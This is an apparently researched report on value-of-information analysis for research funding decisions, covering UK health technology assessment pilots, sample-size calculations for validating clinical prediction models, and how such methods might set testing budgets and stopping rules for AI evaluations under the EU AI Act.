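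The trials provided evidence on how often infections came back. The more serious worry is kidney damage, so the analysts built a chain from one to the other:

1. A child on short courses has a 68% chance of another infection each year.
2. Some infections reach the kidneys. Among three-year-olds, this happens in 40% of girls' infections and 29% of boys'.
3. Kidney infections can leave lasting scars. The chance rises from 6% for a child who has had none to 43% after four.
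4. About 5% of children with scarring go on to kidney failure, and need dialysis or a transplant.

Evidence on the drugs came from four poor-quality trials, and most of the later links came from observational studies and a patient registry. The analysts assigned a probability distribution to nearly every number and ran the simulation.

Daily antibiotics were almost certainly better than short courses in all eight groups, but it was less clear which drug to use. For girls aged three without reflux, cotrimoxazole cost £77 more than trimethoprim and gained 0.0046 more QALYs, or £16,739 per QALY. That made it the best choice at a threshold of £30,000 per QALY, but the probability that it was actually the best was only 46%, against 45% for trimethoprim and 9% for nitrofurantoin.

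| Group | Best choice on average | Chance that it is wrong | EVPI over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Girls aged 3, no reflux | Cotrimoxazole | 54% | £2,242,000 |
| Girls aged 1, no reflux | Cotrimoxazole | 50% | £690,000 |
| Girls aged 3, reflux | Cotrimoxazole | 42% | £612,000 |
| Girls aged 1, reflux | Cotrimoxazole | 27% | £544,000 |
| Boys aged 3, no reflux | Trimethoprim | 23% | £41,000 |
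| Boys aged 3, reflux | Cotrimoxazole | 70% | £23,000 |

The two groups of boys aged one together add about £440,000. Claxton and colleagues concluded that a trial might be worthwhile for girls without reflux but probably not for boys. That may be too strict, because the model used the same estimates of each drug's effect for every group, so a trial in one group would inform the choice in all of them. The £4.6 million total is arguably the right figure to compare with the trial's cost.

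The EVPPI results showed that, for girls aged three without reflux, nearly all the value lay in learning how well the drugs work. Learning about the risk and consequences of kidney failure was worth less than £10,000. Evidence on the drugs' effects after the first six months was worth £1.77 million, against £0.6 million for the first six months, which the existing trials had covered. Another six-month trial was unlikely to be worth its cost. The analysts therefore recommended comparing the antibiotics with one another, rather than with short courses, and following the children for up to three years.

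This is useful advice, and a funder couldn't easily have got it from a vignette. But the analysts left antibiotic resistance out of the model because they had no suitable evidence on it, even though it is an obvious risk of giving children antibiotics every day for three years. Fenwick and colleagues warn against this kind of omission. If the model had included resistance, short courses might have had a real chance of being the best option. It might then have been worth researching whether to use daily antibiotics at all, a question the pilot treated as closed.

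### How the panels reacted

Each analysis took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over ten to twelve weeks. The programme produced 45 vignettes a year, so analysing every topic would have taken about six full-time analysts. Their cost would have been small compared with that of the research, since a single HTA project could cost over £1 million. Some of the programme's senior lecturers, who advised the panels, still asked whether the money would be better spent on writing more vignettes.

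Two panels filled in questionnaires after seeing the asthma, COPD and eye-screening results. Of the 19 members who scored how far the model had contributed to their decision, nine chose the lowest of five marks and three chose one of the top two. Members gave higher marks for how helpful such modelling could be in future, with eight of 21 choosing one of the top two marks, eight the middle mark and five a lower one.

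The eye-screening panel was more dismissive of the model's contribution than the other panel, with six of its ten members giving the lowest mark. Yet the senior lecturers said the analysis had helped to change that panel's decision, though they added that the cause may have been the careful re-examination of the question rather than the VOI figures. The pilot can't separate the two explanations, because building a decision model forces people to specify the patients and the alternatives, which the vignettes had left vague.

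Several complaints were about trust in the models. Panel members wanted more detail on the inputs and assumptions, and the lecturers asked how the models dealt with biased studies. The example of parental massage for asthma shows why these concerns were justified. Its estimated 87% chance of being cost-effective was based on a single trial that a systematic review had rated as poor. The analysts used the trial's published margin of error, which accounts only for chance, not for bias.

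### The pilot for NICE

When NICE's committees appraise a treatment, they can also recommend further research. In the early 2000s they generally did this without formal analysis. Claxton, Eggington and colleagues (2005), in *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations*, tested whether VOI could help. They studied six topics: eye screening again, two groups of drugs that prevent blood clots, flu drugs, treatments for multiple sclerosis and a new way of preparing cervical smears. For all but eye screening, they could reuse the economic model from a completed NICE assessment.

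EVPI ranged from £2.8 million for cervical smears to £865 million for clot-preventing drugs in stroke patients. The committees' recommendations for research on smears therefore looked like a low priority, and their recommendations for research on stroke patients looked like a high one. With figures about 300 times apart, the ranking would probably stay the same even if the models contained considerable error. A ranking of figures as close as £7 million and £14 million would be much less reliable.

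The initial reanalysis took no more than four weeks. Claxton and colleagues expected later analyses to need fewer resources, because NICE was bringing in rules that would require companies and assessors to do most of the groundwork anyway. They thought the hard part was defining the decision, combining the evidence and describing the uncertainty, which an appraisal needs even without VOI. They made an exception for models that simulate patients one by one, which can be too slow to run thousands of times.

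They also found that leaving out an option can distort the estimated value of research even when it doesn't change which treatment NICE recommends. For example, the original assessment of one group of clot-preventing drugs had not considered the possible role of clopidogrel. An AI analysis that compared release with delay but omitted release with safeguards could have the same problem.

### How often analysts have used it since

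Uptake after the pilots was slow. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) searched the 512 reports that the HTA programme published from 2004 to 2013. Of these, 203 combined a systematic review with an economic model, which is roughly the set in which VOI would be possible. Only 25 of those (12%) used it. Most stopped at EVPI or EVPPI, and four calculated EVSI, which a funder needs to choose a trial's size. The use of VOI was also growing more slowly than the number of reports.

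A conference abstract by Espinoza and Gauthier, *Use of Value of Information*, continues the count from 2014 to 2022. Of 693 reports, 130 were reviews with an evaluation or model-based economic studies, and 30 met the criteria for inclusion. The breakdown by method accounts for only 26 of these: 14 with EVPI alone, ten that added EVPPI, and two that added EVSI as well. Thirty of 130 would be 23%, nearly double the earlier share, but the two reviews may not have sorted reports in the same way. The EVSI count is clearer, and it did not rise from the earlier review. Espinoza and Gauthier conclude that use remains scarce.

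Both reviews count analyses that academics published. The number that affected a funding decision could be much smaller.

### When approval stops the trial

VOI also bears on whether patients should get a treatment while research continues. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework*, argue that it is too simple to approve every treatment that looks cost-effective, with more research if worthwhile, and restrict the others to research participants. Their framework orders the necessary judgements in a seven-point checklist and identifies two situations in which NICE should consider an "only in research" restriction even for a treatment that looks cost-effective.

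In one of them, approval would prevent the research. Once the NHS pays for a treatment, patients have little reason to join a trial that might randomly assign them to go without it, and doctors may think it wrong to ask them. The antibiotics pilot faced this problem and excluded children with severe reflux, because their treatment was already so well established that few people would have considered a new randomised trial ethical.

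A committee in this situation has to choose between approving the treatment now and getting the evidence. The invented treatment from the theory section, with a trial of 200 patients per arm, shows how the choice can depend on the trial's length if approval would make the trial impossible. When the results take three years, patients lose £2.9 million by waiting, which is more than the trial's value of £2.5 million after its costs, so approval is better. When they take two years, the loss falls to about £2.0 million and the trial's value after its costs rises to £3.4 million, so "only in research" is better by a little over £1.4 million.

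The other situation involves costs that the health system can't recover. Equipment is the familiar example, but Claxton and colleagues point out that many ordinary treatments have such costs too. When a treatment costs a lot at the start and improves health slowly over the following years, treating each new patient produces a net loss at first. If a trial then shows that the treatment doesn't work, the NHS can stop treating new patients but can't recover what it spent on earlier ones. If these costs are large enough, "only in research" or even rejection can be better than approval, although researchers could still run the trial after approval.

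Claxton and colleagues reviewed NICE's guidance up to January 2010 and concluded that NICE could use these categories more widely than it had. They also wanted research funders to be more involved in appraisals, since restricting use to research makes little sense if nobody pays for a study.

### What NICE asks for now

As of March 2026, NICE's manual requires much of what a VOI analysis needs. Companies and assessors should normally run a probabilistic model. They should report the chance that the treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, along with the "error probability", the chance that it isn't.

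EVPI depends on more than the probability of error. In the antibiotics pilot, a committee that looked only at that probability would have worried most about the group with the least at stake. The chance of error was highest, at 70%, for boys aged three with reflux, but perfect information for them was worth only £23,000. Few boys of that age have the condition, so even a likely mistake costs the NHS little. For girls aged one with reflux, the chance of error was 27%, and perfect information was worth more than 20 times as much.

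NICE allows a company to include a timeline of its studies, showing which uncertainties each set of future results might reduce. For instance, new results from a randomised trial might settle how well a drug works compared with the alternatives, while a later study without a control group might show how long patients survive. The timeline lists what the NHS could learn and when. An EVSI calculation would also estimate the value of that information.

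That difference matters most for managed access, under which the NHS pays for a promising medicine for a limited time while more data come in. It is close to what Claxton and colleagues call "approval with research". The company and the health service agree in advance what data to collect, and the company must submit that evidence when NICE reappraises the medicine. The Cancer Drugs Fund pays for cancer medicines on these terms. According to Espinoza and Gauthier, the Fund doesn't require VOI analysis, even though frameworks for handling uncertainty in NICE's methods guide recommend it.

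An EVPPI calculation could be particularly helpful here. Data from routine NHS care can show how long treated patients live, but without randomisation they are much weaker evidence of how long the same patients would have lived on another drug. If most of the value of further information lies in that comparison, several years of managed access could leave the committee nearly as unsure as it was at the start.

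### Why uptake has been low

An analyst who has followed NICE's rules can work out EVPI in minutes, so lack of time, the usual explanation, does not fit EVPI well. Time was an obstacle for EVSI, which used to require nested simulation. Faster methods such as regression became available during the 2010s, but only two of the HTA reports from 2014 to 2022 calculated EVSI. This may be partly because new methods take years to spread, but if computing had been the main obstacle, one would expect more than two reports to have included it.

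Building the decision model takes most of the time, and an AI developer would have less to work with than the HTA pilot's analysts, who could draw on published trials, disease registries and a standard measure of health. A developer deciding whether to release an AI model has few equivalents, so six weeks is probably a low estimate for a first attempt.

Lack of skill is a more plausible barrier. Claxton and colleagues wrote in 2005 that, for most types of model, the main limit was the number of people able to do the analysis, and they recommended training as a cheap remedy. The people who receive the results need some training too. In the 2004 pilot, six of the ten members of the eye-screening panel gave the model the second-lowest possible mark for being easy to understand.

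Training won't remove distrust of the models, and some of that distrust is reasonable. One comment from the senior lecturers asked whether results that contradict what panel members already believe make the model less plausible or show why it was needed. There is no general answer, but the best reply in the 2004 pilot is to let panels challenge an analysis before they vote, and to rerun it with their assumptions. The disagreement matters only if the rerun changes the ranking of topics, in which case the panel has at least found out which assumption the decision depends on.

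Care and research have separate budgets, which is the barrier that better methods can't remove. An EVPI of £865 million represents a benefit to NHS patients but adds nothing to the research budget. A funder with a fixed budget also needs to know which studies give the most benefit per pound, and EVPI can't show that. Claxton and colleagues noted in 2004 that comparing topics by EVPI works only if research costs about the same and resolves about as much uncertainty in each. Otherwise the funder needs the EVSI of every candidate study, which analysts rarely calculate.

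The case for VOI-guided funding still rests mainly on theory, because neither pilot measured whether patients gained more from research chosen this way, and the two reviews of uptake counted analyses without examining what came of them. Researchers could test the theory by taking trials that had an EVSI estimate before they began and comparing how often their results changed a recommendation with how often the model had predicted a change. The six EVSI analyses in nearly two decades of HTA reports would be too few for this comparison.

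## Validation studies of clinical prediction models

A clinical prediction model uses facts such as age and blood pressure to estimate a patient's risk of some event. Before doctors rely on one in a new population, researchers normally run an external validation study, which tests the model on a sample from that population. In *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation*, Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2025) use EVSI to calculate how much a sample of a given size is worth. As far as they know, nobody had done this for prediction models before.

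Validating a clinical prediction model is closer to AI evaluation than a drug trial is, because it tests an algorithm on a set of cases. Value-of-information analyses of these validation studies also rank the options without putting a money value on any outcome, which could help an AI developer who has nothing like a QALY.

### The risk threshold as an exchange rate

To act on a predicted risk, a doctor needs a threshold, t, and treats anyone whose predicted risk is at or above it. For statins, doctors often use a threshold of 7.5% to 10% risk of cardiovascular disease.

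Choosing a threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of error is. Let B be the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the event, and H the harm of treating someone who wouldn't. If the threshold is t, the doctor is indifferent about treating a patient whose risk is t, so t × B = (1 − t) × H. Rearranging gives H/B = t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 10% this ratio is 1/9, so the benefit of treating one person who would have the event equals the harm of treating nine who wouldn't.

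Clinical net benefit uses this ratio to put both kinds of result in one unit:

clinical net benefit = true positives per person − false positives per person × t/(1 − t)

A true positive is a treated patient who would have had the event, and a false positive is a treated patient who would not. The doctor could also ignore the model and treat everyone or no one, so a useful model has to do better than both. Let p be the share of patients who have the event, se the model's sensitivity (the share of those patients it flags) and sp its specificity (the share of the other patients it doesn't flag).

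| Option | Clinical net benefit |
| --- | --- |
| Use the model | p × se − (1 − p)(1 − sp) × t/(1 − t) |
| Treat everyone | p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) |
| Treat no one | 0 |

The threshold replaces the price, but choosing it still requires a value judgement. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the ratio of harm to benefit is typically subjective and varies between doctors and between patients. Researchers therefore usually calculate clinical net benefit over a range of thresholds. The formula leaves out the cost of running the model, so ranking options by net benefit assumes that they cost about the same to implement.

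### Computing EVSI for a validation study

The calculation needs a prior for p, se and sp. Sadatsafavi and colleagues use beta distributions, which work like counts of patients. Beta(3, 7), for instance, represents what someone would know from ten patients, three of whom had the event. The fastest of their three algorithms goes like this:

1. Draw a possible true value for each of p, se and sp from the priors.
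2. Calculate the true clinical net benefit of all three options from these values.
3. Simulate a study of N patients: how many have the event, how many of those the model flags, and how many of the rest it leaves unflagged.
4. Add the simulated counts to the prior counts, and calculate the updated averages of p, se and sp.
5. Choose the option that looks best on the updated averages, and record its true clinical net benefit from step 2.
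6. Repeat many times and average the recorded values. Subtract the average true clinical net benefit of the option that is best on current information. The difference is the EVSI.

Updating a beta distribution takes only addition, so no inner simulation loop is needed. Of the other two algorithms, which are for harder cases, one resamples patients from a pilot study and can simulate missing data, and the other allows priors in which sensitivity and specificity are correlated.

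### The heart attack case study

The case study uses GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used data from the 17,796 patients outside the United States to fit a model that predicts death within 30 days. They then pretended to have data on only 500 of the 23,034 American patients and asked what a larger American validation study would be worth.

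Of the 500 pilot patients, 43 died. At a threshold of 2%, one true positive is worth 49 false positives, and the pilot results were as follows:

| Option | Dying patients flagged | Survivors flagged | Net true positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the model | 41 | 310 | 34.7 |
| Treat everyone | 43 | 457 | 33.7 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model missed two patients who died and spared 147 survivors from treatment. Avoiding those 147 treatments counts as much as three true positives, so the model beats treating everyone by one true positive in 500 patients. If it had missed one more patient who died, the two options would have tied.

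Because the result was so close, more evidence is valuable. EVPI was 0.00125 true positives per patient. Sadatsafavi and colleagues multiplied this by the roughly 800,000 heart attacks in the United States each year to get 1,004 true positives a year, or 49,188 false positives avoided. A study of 1,000 patients had an EVSI of 806 true positives a year, about 80% of the EVPI. Beyond about 4,000 patients, the EVSI curve was almost flat. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the model's advantage was so large that EVPI was zero.

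A true positive here is a dying patient correctly identified as high risk, whether or not treatment would save them. The scaling assumes that one national panel decides for every patient. For a hospital that treats 400 heart attacks a year, the same study of 1,000 patients would be worth about 0.4 true positives a year.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. Sadatsafavi and colleagues used a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), for each quantity. For sensitivity, this is equivalent to adding two imaginary patients who die, one caught by the model and one missed. The extra miss removes almost all of the model's lead. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) analyzed the same trial earlier and put EVPI at 400 true positives a year rather than 1,004. Recalculating EVPI from the pilot counts without the flat prior also gives about 400. When the pilot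 contains only two missed deaths, even a prior meant to express ignorance can more than double the apparent value of a study.

### Comparison with the usual sample-size rules

Riley and colleagues describe the usual method in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. The researcher decides how precisely the study should estimate each measure of performance, calculates the sample size each one needs, and takes the largest. Three common measures are:

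- the c-statistic, which is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to one who doesn't
- the ratio of observed to expected events
- the calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, compare these rules with VOI for a different model, ISARIC 4C, which predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. They pretend that London did not take part in the original study and ask how many patients a validation there would need.

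| Measure | Sample size under the usual rules | Sample size for 90% assurance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c-statistic | 359 | 399 |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 425 | 522 |
| Calibration slope | 1,056 | 1,181 |
| Clinical net benefit | 149 | 306 |

For the first three measures, "90% assurance" means a 90% chance of reaching the target precision. For clinical net benefit, it means a 90% chance of identifying the best option at a 20% threshold.

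The calibration slope determines the required sample size under both approaches. Increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 would raise the expected gain in clinical net benefit by only 8.8%, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommended 522. Their recommendation is a compromise between precision and value, because they did not calculate the sample size beyond which adding another patient would not be worth the cost.

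They also assumed that the decision-maker will rely only on the new data and discard the prior, as is current practice. This wastes a good deal of evidence, since what was already known about how often patients deteriorate was equivalent to a sample of 281. It could also make a very small study harmful, because a misleading result would replace better evidence.

Requiring statistical significance can greatly increase the sample size a study needs. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical model for deciding which men need a prostate biopsy. In a study of 600 men, using the model at a 10% threshold avoids a net nine biopsies per 100 men compared with performing a biopsy on everyone, but the difference is not quite significant (p = 0.058). For reasonable power, the study would need about 12,000 men at a 7.5% threshold and more than 250,000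 at 5%.

The usual precision rules are easier to defend when doctors tell patients their predicted risk and let them apply their own thresholds, because calibration then matters across the whole range of risks. But if the model is used only to decide who gets one treatment, the rules can require more data than that decision needs. In the heart attack study, the rules would require the same number of patients for a 5% threshold as for a 2% threshold, although further evidence had no value at 5%.

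Most studies of medical AI don't yet report the clinical net benefit that an EVSI calculation would start from. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) found that 190 of 1,063 studies included decision-curve analysis, which plots net benefit against the threshold. *Clinical value claims in multimodal AI outpace supporting evidence* (2026), a review of medical AI that combines several kinds of data, found that 9.9% of an older group of studies and an estimated 24.1% of a newer group analyzed usefulness for decisions.

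### The cost of the study

With a threshold, we can rank the three options, but we can't tell whether a validation study is worth its cost, because EVSI is measured in true positives and the budget in money. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give a formula for ENBS that subtracts the effort of recruiting each patient, expressed in true positives, but they don't apply it. They argue that a full economic analysis would need a complicated model of long-term outcomes, and should wait until somebody has measured how using the prediction model affects costs.

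A break-even calculation can inform some decisions without an exact price for a true positive. Suppose the American heart attack study costs $1,000 per patient and informs one year of decisions. The first 1,000 patients cost $1 million and bring 806 true positives, so they are worth recruiting if a true positive is worth more than about $1,240. Another 3,000 patients cost $3 million and add at most 198 true positives, which is at least $15,000 each. A funder who is sure that a true positive is worth more than $1,240 can approve the smaller study, but would need a better estimate of the price to choose between the two sizes.

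### What carries over to AI

This method suits a filter that blocks fraudulent requests to a chatbot. Suppose 2% of requests are fraudulent, and the developer would accept 19 wrongly blocked requests to stop one fraud, which implies a threshold of 5%. A filter that catches 80% of frauds and wrongly blocks 6% of legitimate requests has a net benefit of 12.9 frauds stopped per 1,000 requests, compared with zero for blocking nothing and −31.6 for blocking everything. The developer can label a random sample of real requests and use the algorithm above to decide how many more to label.

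This works because frauds are common and, in the example, about equally harmful. If only one request in a million seeks help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. The developer then has to invent test cases, and the measured sensitivity is accurate only to the extent that those cases resemble real attempts. A single threshold would also give a request from an amateur with no chance of success the same weight as one from a capable group.

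Even when attempts are rare, the exchange rate between stopped attempts and wrongful blocks isn't always a problem. A filter that catches 90% of these attempts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of other requests is better than no filter if stopping one attempt is worth more than about 1,100 wrongful blocks. Many people would probably agree that it is without knowing the exact rate, but the 90% catch rate is the weak point in this comparison.

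The decision to release a new AI model fits this approach less well. The two errors are withholding a safe model and releasing a dangerous one, and a developer doesn't have thousands of similar releases from which to estimate how often each occurs. Much of the disagreement about release is also over how much worse one error is than the other, so asking people to state a threshold would only restate that disagreement.

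Even for a filter, the test cases have to resemble the cases in use. Sadatsafavi and colleagues limit their EVSI to the uncertainty from a finite sample and assume that the sample comes from the right population. Performance can vary a lot between populations. In the COVID-19 example, the 95% interval for the average gap between observed and predicted risk was −0.12 to 0.09 across regions, but about −0.25 to 0.24 for a single new region. An AI developer with good average results across several groups of users should be similarly cautious about a new group.

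The value of further validation also depends on whether one body decides for everyone. Wynants, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models in Multicenter Studies*, examined ADNEX, a model for diagnosing ovarian cancer, using results from 36 centres. For a single decision on adopting ADNEX everywhere, the expected value of perfect information was zero. But there was a 3% chance that treating everyone or no one would be better in a centre outside the study. If every centre could learn its own best option, a net 1,134 false positives would be avoided a year, assuming 350,000 tumours. By analogy, further testing of an AI system might be worthless to a developer making one release decision but still useful to hospitals or companies that each decide whether to use it.

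Finally, the model has to stay fixed, because a validation study measures one version. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, consider models that developers might refit on different data. They fitted a heart attack model to 1,231 GUSTO patients, then used 1,717 others to estimate its advantage over the better of treating everyone and treating no one. At a 2% threshold, 58% of the variance in that estimate came from the limited data used to fit the model, so testing on more patients could remove only the other 42%. At a 10% threshold, the share from fitting was 26%. A developer who expects to retrain a system soon may therefore learn less from a larger test than the EVSI for the current version implies.

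## AI evaluation practice: testing rules, stopping tools and a deployed agent

In the European Union, how much to test an AI model is partly a legal question. The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling a model, were due to follow a year later. Most providers are likely to show compliance by following the Act's code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is voluntary, but regulators presume anyone who follows it is complying with the Act.

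EU law also limits what the regulator can demand. Under the principle of proportionality, a measure has to be suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, work out what each condition means for an AI evaluation:

- **Suitable.** The evaluation gives at least a minimum amount of information about the risk.
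- **Necessary.** No other evaluation gives as much information with less burden on the provider.
- **Balanced.** The burden does not clearly outweigh the benefit.

Several of them work at the Commission's AI Office, which ran the workshops behind the article, though they write in a personal capacity.

They judge how informative an evaluation is by whether it is realistic, sensitive enough to register changes in ability, specific to the risk in question, and rigorous as a measurement. Burden includes the money, computing power and staff time needed to develop and run the evaluation, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to the provider's service.

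If we plot effectiveness against burden, the necessary evaluations form a frontier, along which getting more information requires accepting more burden. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with three tests of whether a model could help someone find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software.

| Test | What it offers | Burden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the code that contains a planted flaw, so failure is informative but success is weak evidence of danger | Low, because it is self-contained and cheap to run |
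| BountyBench | Covers more stages of an attack in conditions closer to those of human experts, and shows where the model fails | Higher, because evaluators have to set up and coordinate several systems |
| CyberGym | Tests the whole task on a larger and more varied set of flaws | Apparently the highest |

They conclude that all three belong on the frontier, because each can reach some level of effectiveness more cheaply than either of the others could. They judge this from the tests' designs and give no prices or measured effectiveness. One author, Vasilios Mavroudis, also co-wrote HonestCyberEval, and another declares equity in Irregular, an AI security company.

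A regulator cannot use the frontier alone to decide which test to require. Mougan and colleagues say that weighing informational value against burden is an open challenge and ultimately requires a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". In the meantime, they suggest a tiered approach that starts with cheap tests and moves to more demanding ones if the model does well. The JRC, the Commission's research service, also recommends keeping the most expensive tests for models that are above a capability threshold or meant for high-risk uses.

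### Choosing a point on the frontier

VOI analysis could supply part of the balancing step. Suppose a hypothetical regulator has to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards against hacking. The model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would cause €50 million of harm under ordinary safeguards. Stronger safeguards would prevent the harm but cost users and the provider €8 million, whether or not the model is dangerous. Without a test, the regulator should accept ordinary safeguards, because their expected loss of €5 million is less than €8 million. EVPI is €4.2 million.

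An easy test costs €50,000. A dangerous model succeeds at it 98% of the time and a safe one 40% of the time. A realistic test costs €1 million, and a dangerous model succeeds at it 95% of the time and a safe one 5% of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

| Testing plan | Expected loss from the decision | EVSI | Expected cost of testing | EVSI minus cost |
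| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy test only | €3.76m | €1.24m | €0.05m | €1.19m |
| Realistic test only | €1.37m | €3.63m | €1.00m | €2.63m |
| Easy test, then the realistic one if the model succeeds | €1.23m | €3.77m | €0.51m | €3.26m |

The tiered plan is the best of the three. If the model fails the easy test, the chance that it is dangerous drops to about 0.4% and the expected harm to €0.18 million, so even a perfect second test would not be worth €1 million.

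The result depends on the regulator's beliefs about the risk. If the regulator initially put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1%, none of these plans would cover its cost. If a dangerous model would do only €5 million of harm, both tests would be worthless, because the regulator would keep ordinary safeguards whatever the results. An evaluation could satisfy all four of Mougan and colleagues' criteria for informativeness and still have no chance of changing anyone's decision, although they do include the model's risk profile among the things to weigh.

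They also say that no single metric can capture how informative an evaluation is, because one test may be better on one aspect of a risk and worse on another. EVSI is a single metric, but it measures a test's value only for a particular decision. If regulators, providers and outside researchers use the same result for different purposes, an EVSI calculated for one of those uses will understate the result's total value.

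The legal standard differs from ordinary VOI in other ways. It takes a provider's size into account, so a €1 million test could be proportionate for a large company and excessive for a small one, whereas VOI normally gives a euro the same value whoever spends it. EU law also includes a precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues interpret as favouring testing until evaluators are adequately confident, while a risk-neutral calculation might justify stopping sooner. The law rules out only a clear imbalance, so a rough calculation may be enough.

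### Stopping at a precision target

Evaluators can also make a given test cheaper. They usually run each item several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. With 200 tasks, 1,000 items per task and five repetitions, testing one model takes a million runs. Evaluators normally fix the number of runs in advance, even though some results become clear much sooner than others.

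The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, a free tool that ends sampling early. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes how it works. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the model's true success rate with a stated probability (97% by default). It ends sampling once the interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen. A width of 0.05, for example, means the estimate is precise to about 2.5 percentage points either way. It applies this rule to single items and to groups of items, such as all the results for one model on one task.

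A fallback rule stops sampling when the interval has almost stopped narrowing, for cases where reaching the target would take too many runs. Intervals always narrow more slowly as a sample grows, and another thousand runs could still matter if the estimate is close to a break-even point. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, a summary for evaluators, therefore overstates the case when it says that the data at this stage has "nothing more to tell us".

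A model that can do something dangerous once in 200 attempts will probably fail the first 50, and its success rate will appear to be precisely measured at zero. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target.

Pilditch tested optstop on nine evaluations of about 2,000 runs each. He let every evaluation finish and recorded where the tool would have stopped it. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores would have changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

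These savings may not carry over to the evaluations AISI most wants to make cheaper, in which an AI agent works on one long task and may use hundreds of millions of tokens. Pilditch's nine evaluations used question-answering and writing benchmarks, with about 200 items and ten repetitions of each. A team that can afford only two or three attempts at each task has much less to cut, although each run it avoids saves more money. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80%, so an estimate can be less certain than its interval suggests.

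The user has to choose the target width. Pilditch advises setting it according to the intended use, with tighter targets for high-stakes safety evaluations, but gives no method for deriving it from a decision. For example, a developer might plan to add safeguards if a model succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a harmful task. If the true rate is 60%, estimating it to within 2.5 points takes about 1,800 independent runs. After 50 runs, the interval would already be about 45% to 75%, and the developer would add safeguards at any rate in that range.

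If the true rate is 19%, the developer reaches the precision target after about 1,160 runs, and the interval still includes 20%. More runs might show whether the rate is above or below 20%. But the two options are almost equally good at 19%, so choosing the wrong one would make very little difference. A fixed precision target doesn't account for the distance to the break-even point or the consequences of a mistake.

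### Mixing cheap and expensive raters

Some evaluations cost more to score than to run, because a human expert may have to read each answer. An AI rater is cheaper but makes more mistakes. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine human and AI ratings.

The cheap rater scores every answer, and the expensive rater also scores a random share p of them. The evaluator averages the cheap scores and then adds a correction based on the answers that both have scored. Each disagreement is divided by p, so that it also represents answers the expensive rater did not see. On average, this removes the cheap rater's bias. The share that gives the most precise estimate for a given budget is:

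p = √[(cost of cheap rating ÷ cost of expensive rating) × M/(V − M)]

V is the variance of the expensive ratings, and M is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores. For example, if human experts would pass half the answers, V is 0.25, and if the AI rater disagrees with them on 5% of answers, M is 0.05. If an AI rating costs $0.10 and a human rating $10, humans should check 5% of the answers. With $1,000, humans alone could rate 100 answers, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. With the mixture, the AI can rate about 1,670 answers and humans can check 83 of them, which reduces the standard error to 2.7 points. The mixture could match the precision of the human ratings alone for 29% of the money.

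At these prices, the cheap rater stops being useful once its rate of disagreement with the experts reaches just under 25%, and the formula then sends every answer to a human. The method can save more if the evaluator can predict which answers the cheap rater will get wrong and send those to the expensive rater more often.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this by estimating how often GPT-4's answers beat those of Claude 2.1. They needed about 40% of the usual budget to reach a typical error of 5 points. However, both raters were AI models. The expensive one took a majority vote over ten judgements by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, so the method could correct for the cheap rater's disagreements with Gemini but not for Gemini's own mistakes. They also took V and M from earlier comparisons of other models. The improvement was smaller when they estimated V and M from the first 200 answers instead.

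The evaluator has to supply the budget, just as an optstop user has to supply the precision. VOI analysis could help set either one by comparing the value of a slightly better estimate with its cost. Often, the best choice would be to spend some of the savings on more evidence. In the invented drug trial from the theory section, the best size was about 300 patients per arm at £5,000 per patient, but it would be about 675 at 29% of that price.

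### Stopping rules based on a decision

A few researchers use EVSI to decide how much to test an AI system. *HB-PVI* (2026) applies it to software that recognises a person's activity. The choice is whether to adapt the software to each user or keep the general version, and labelled examples from that user would help to decide. In the main analysis, the EVSI of one more label was exactly zero for all 47 participants, so under this rule no labels were collected and the general version was kept. A precision target would normally have required some labels, even though they were not expected to change the choice.

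This rule is based only on the value of the next label, so it can stop too soon, because ten labels may change a decision that one label can't. The regulator's two tests show the same problem when the initial chance of danger is 1%. The easy test has no value alone, because success would raise that chance only to 2.4%, which is too low to justify stronger safeguards. But a plan that follows the easy test with the realistic test is worth €0.23 million before costs.

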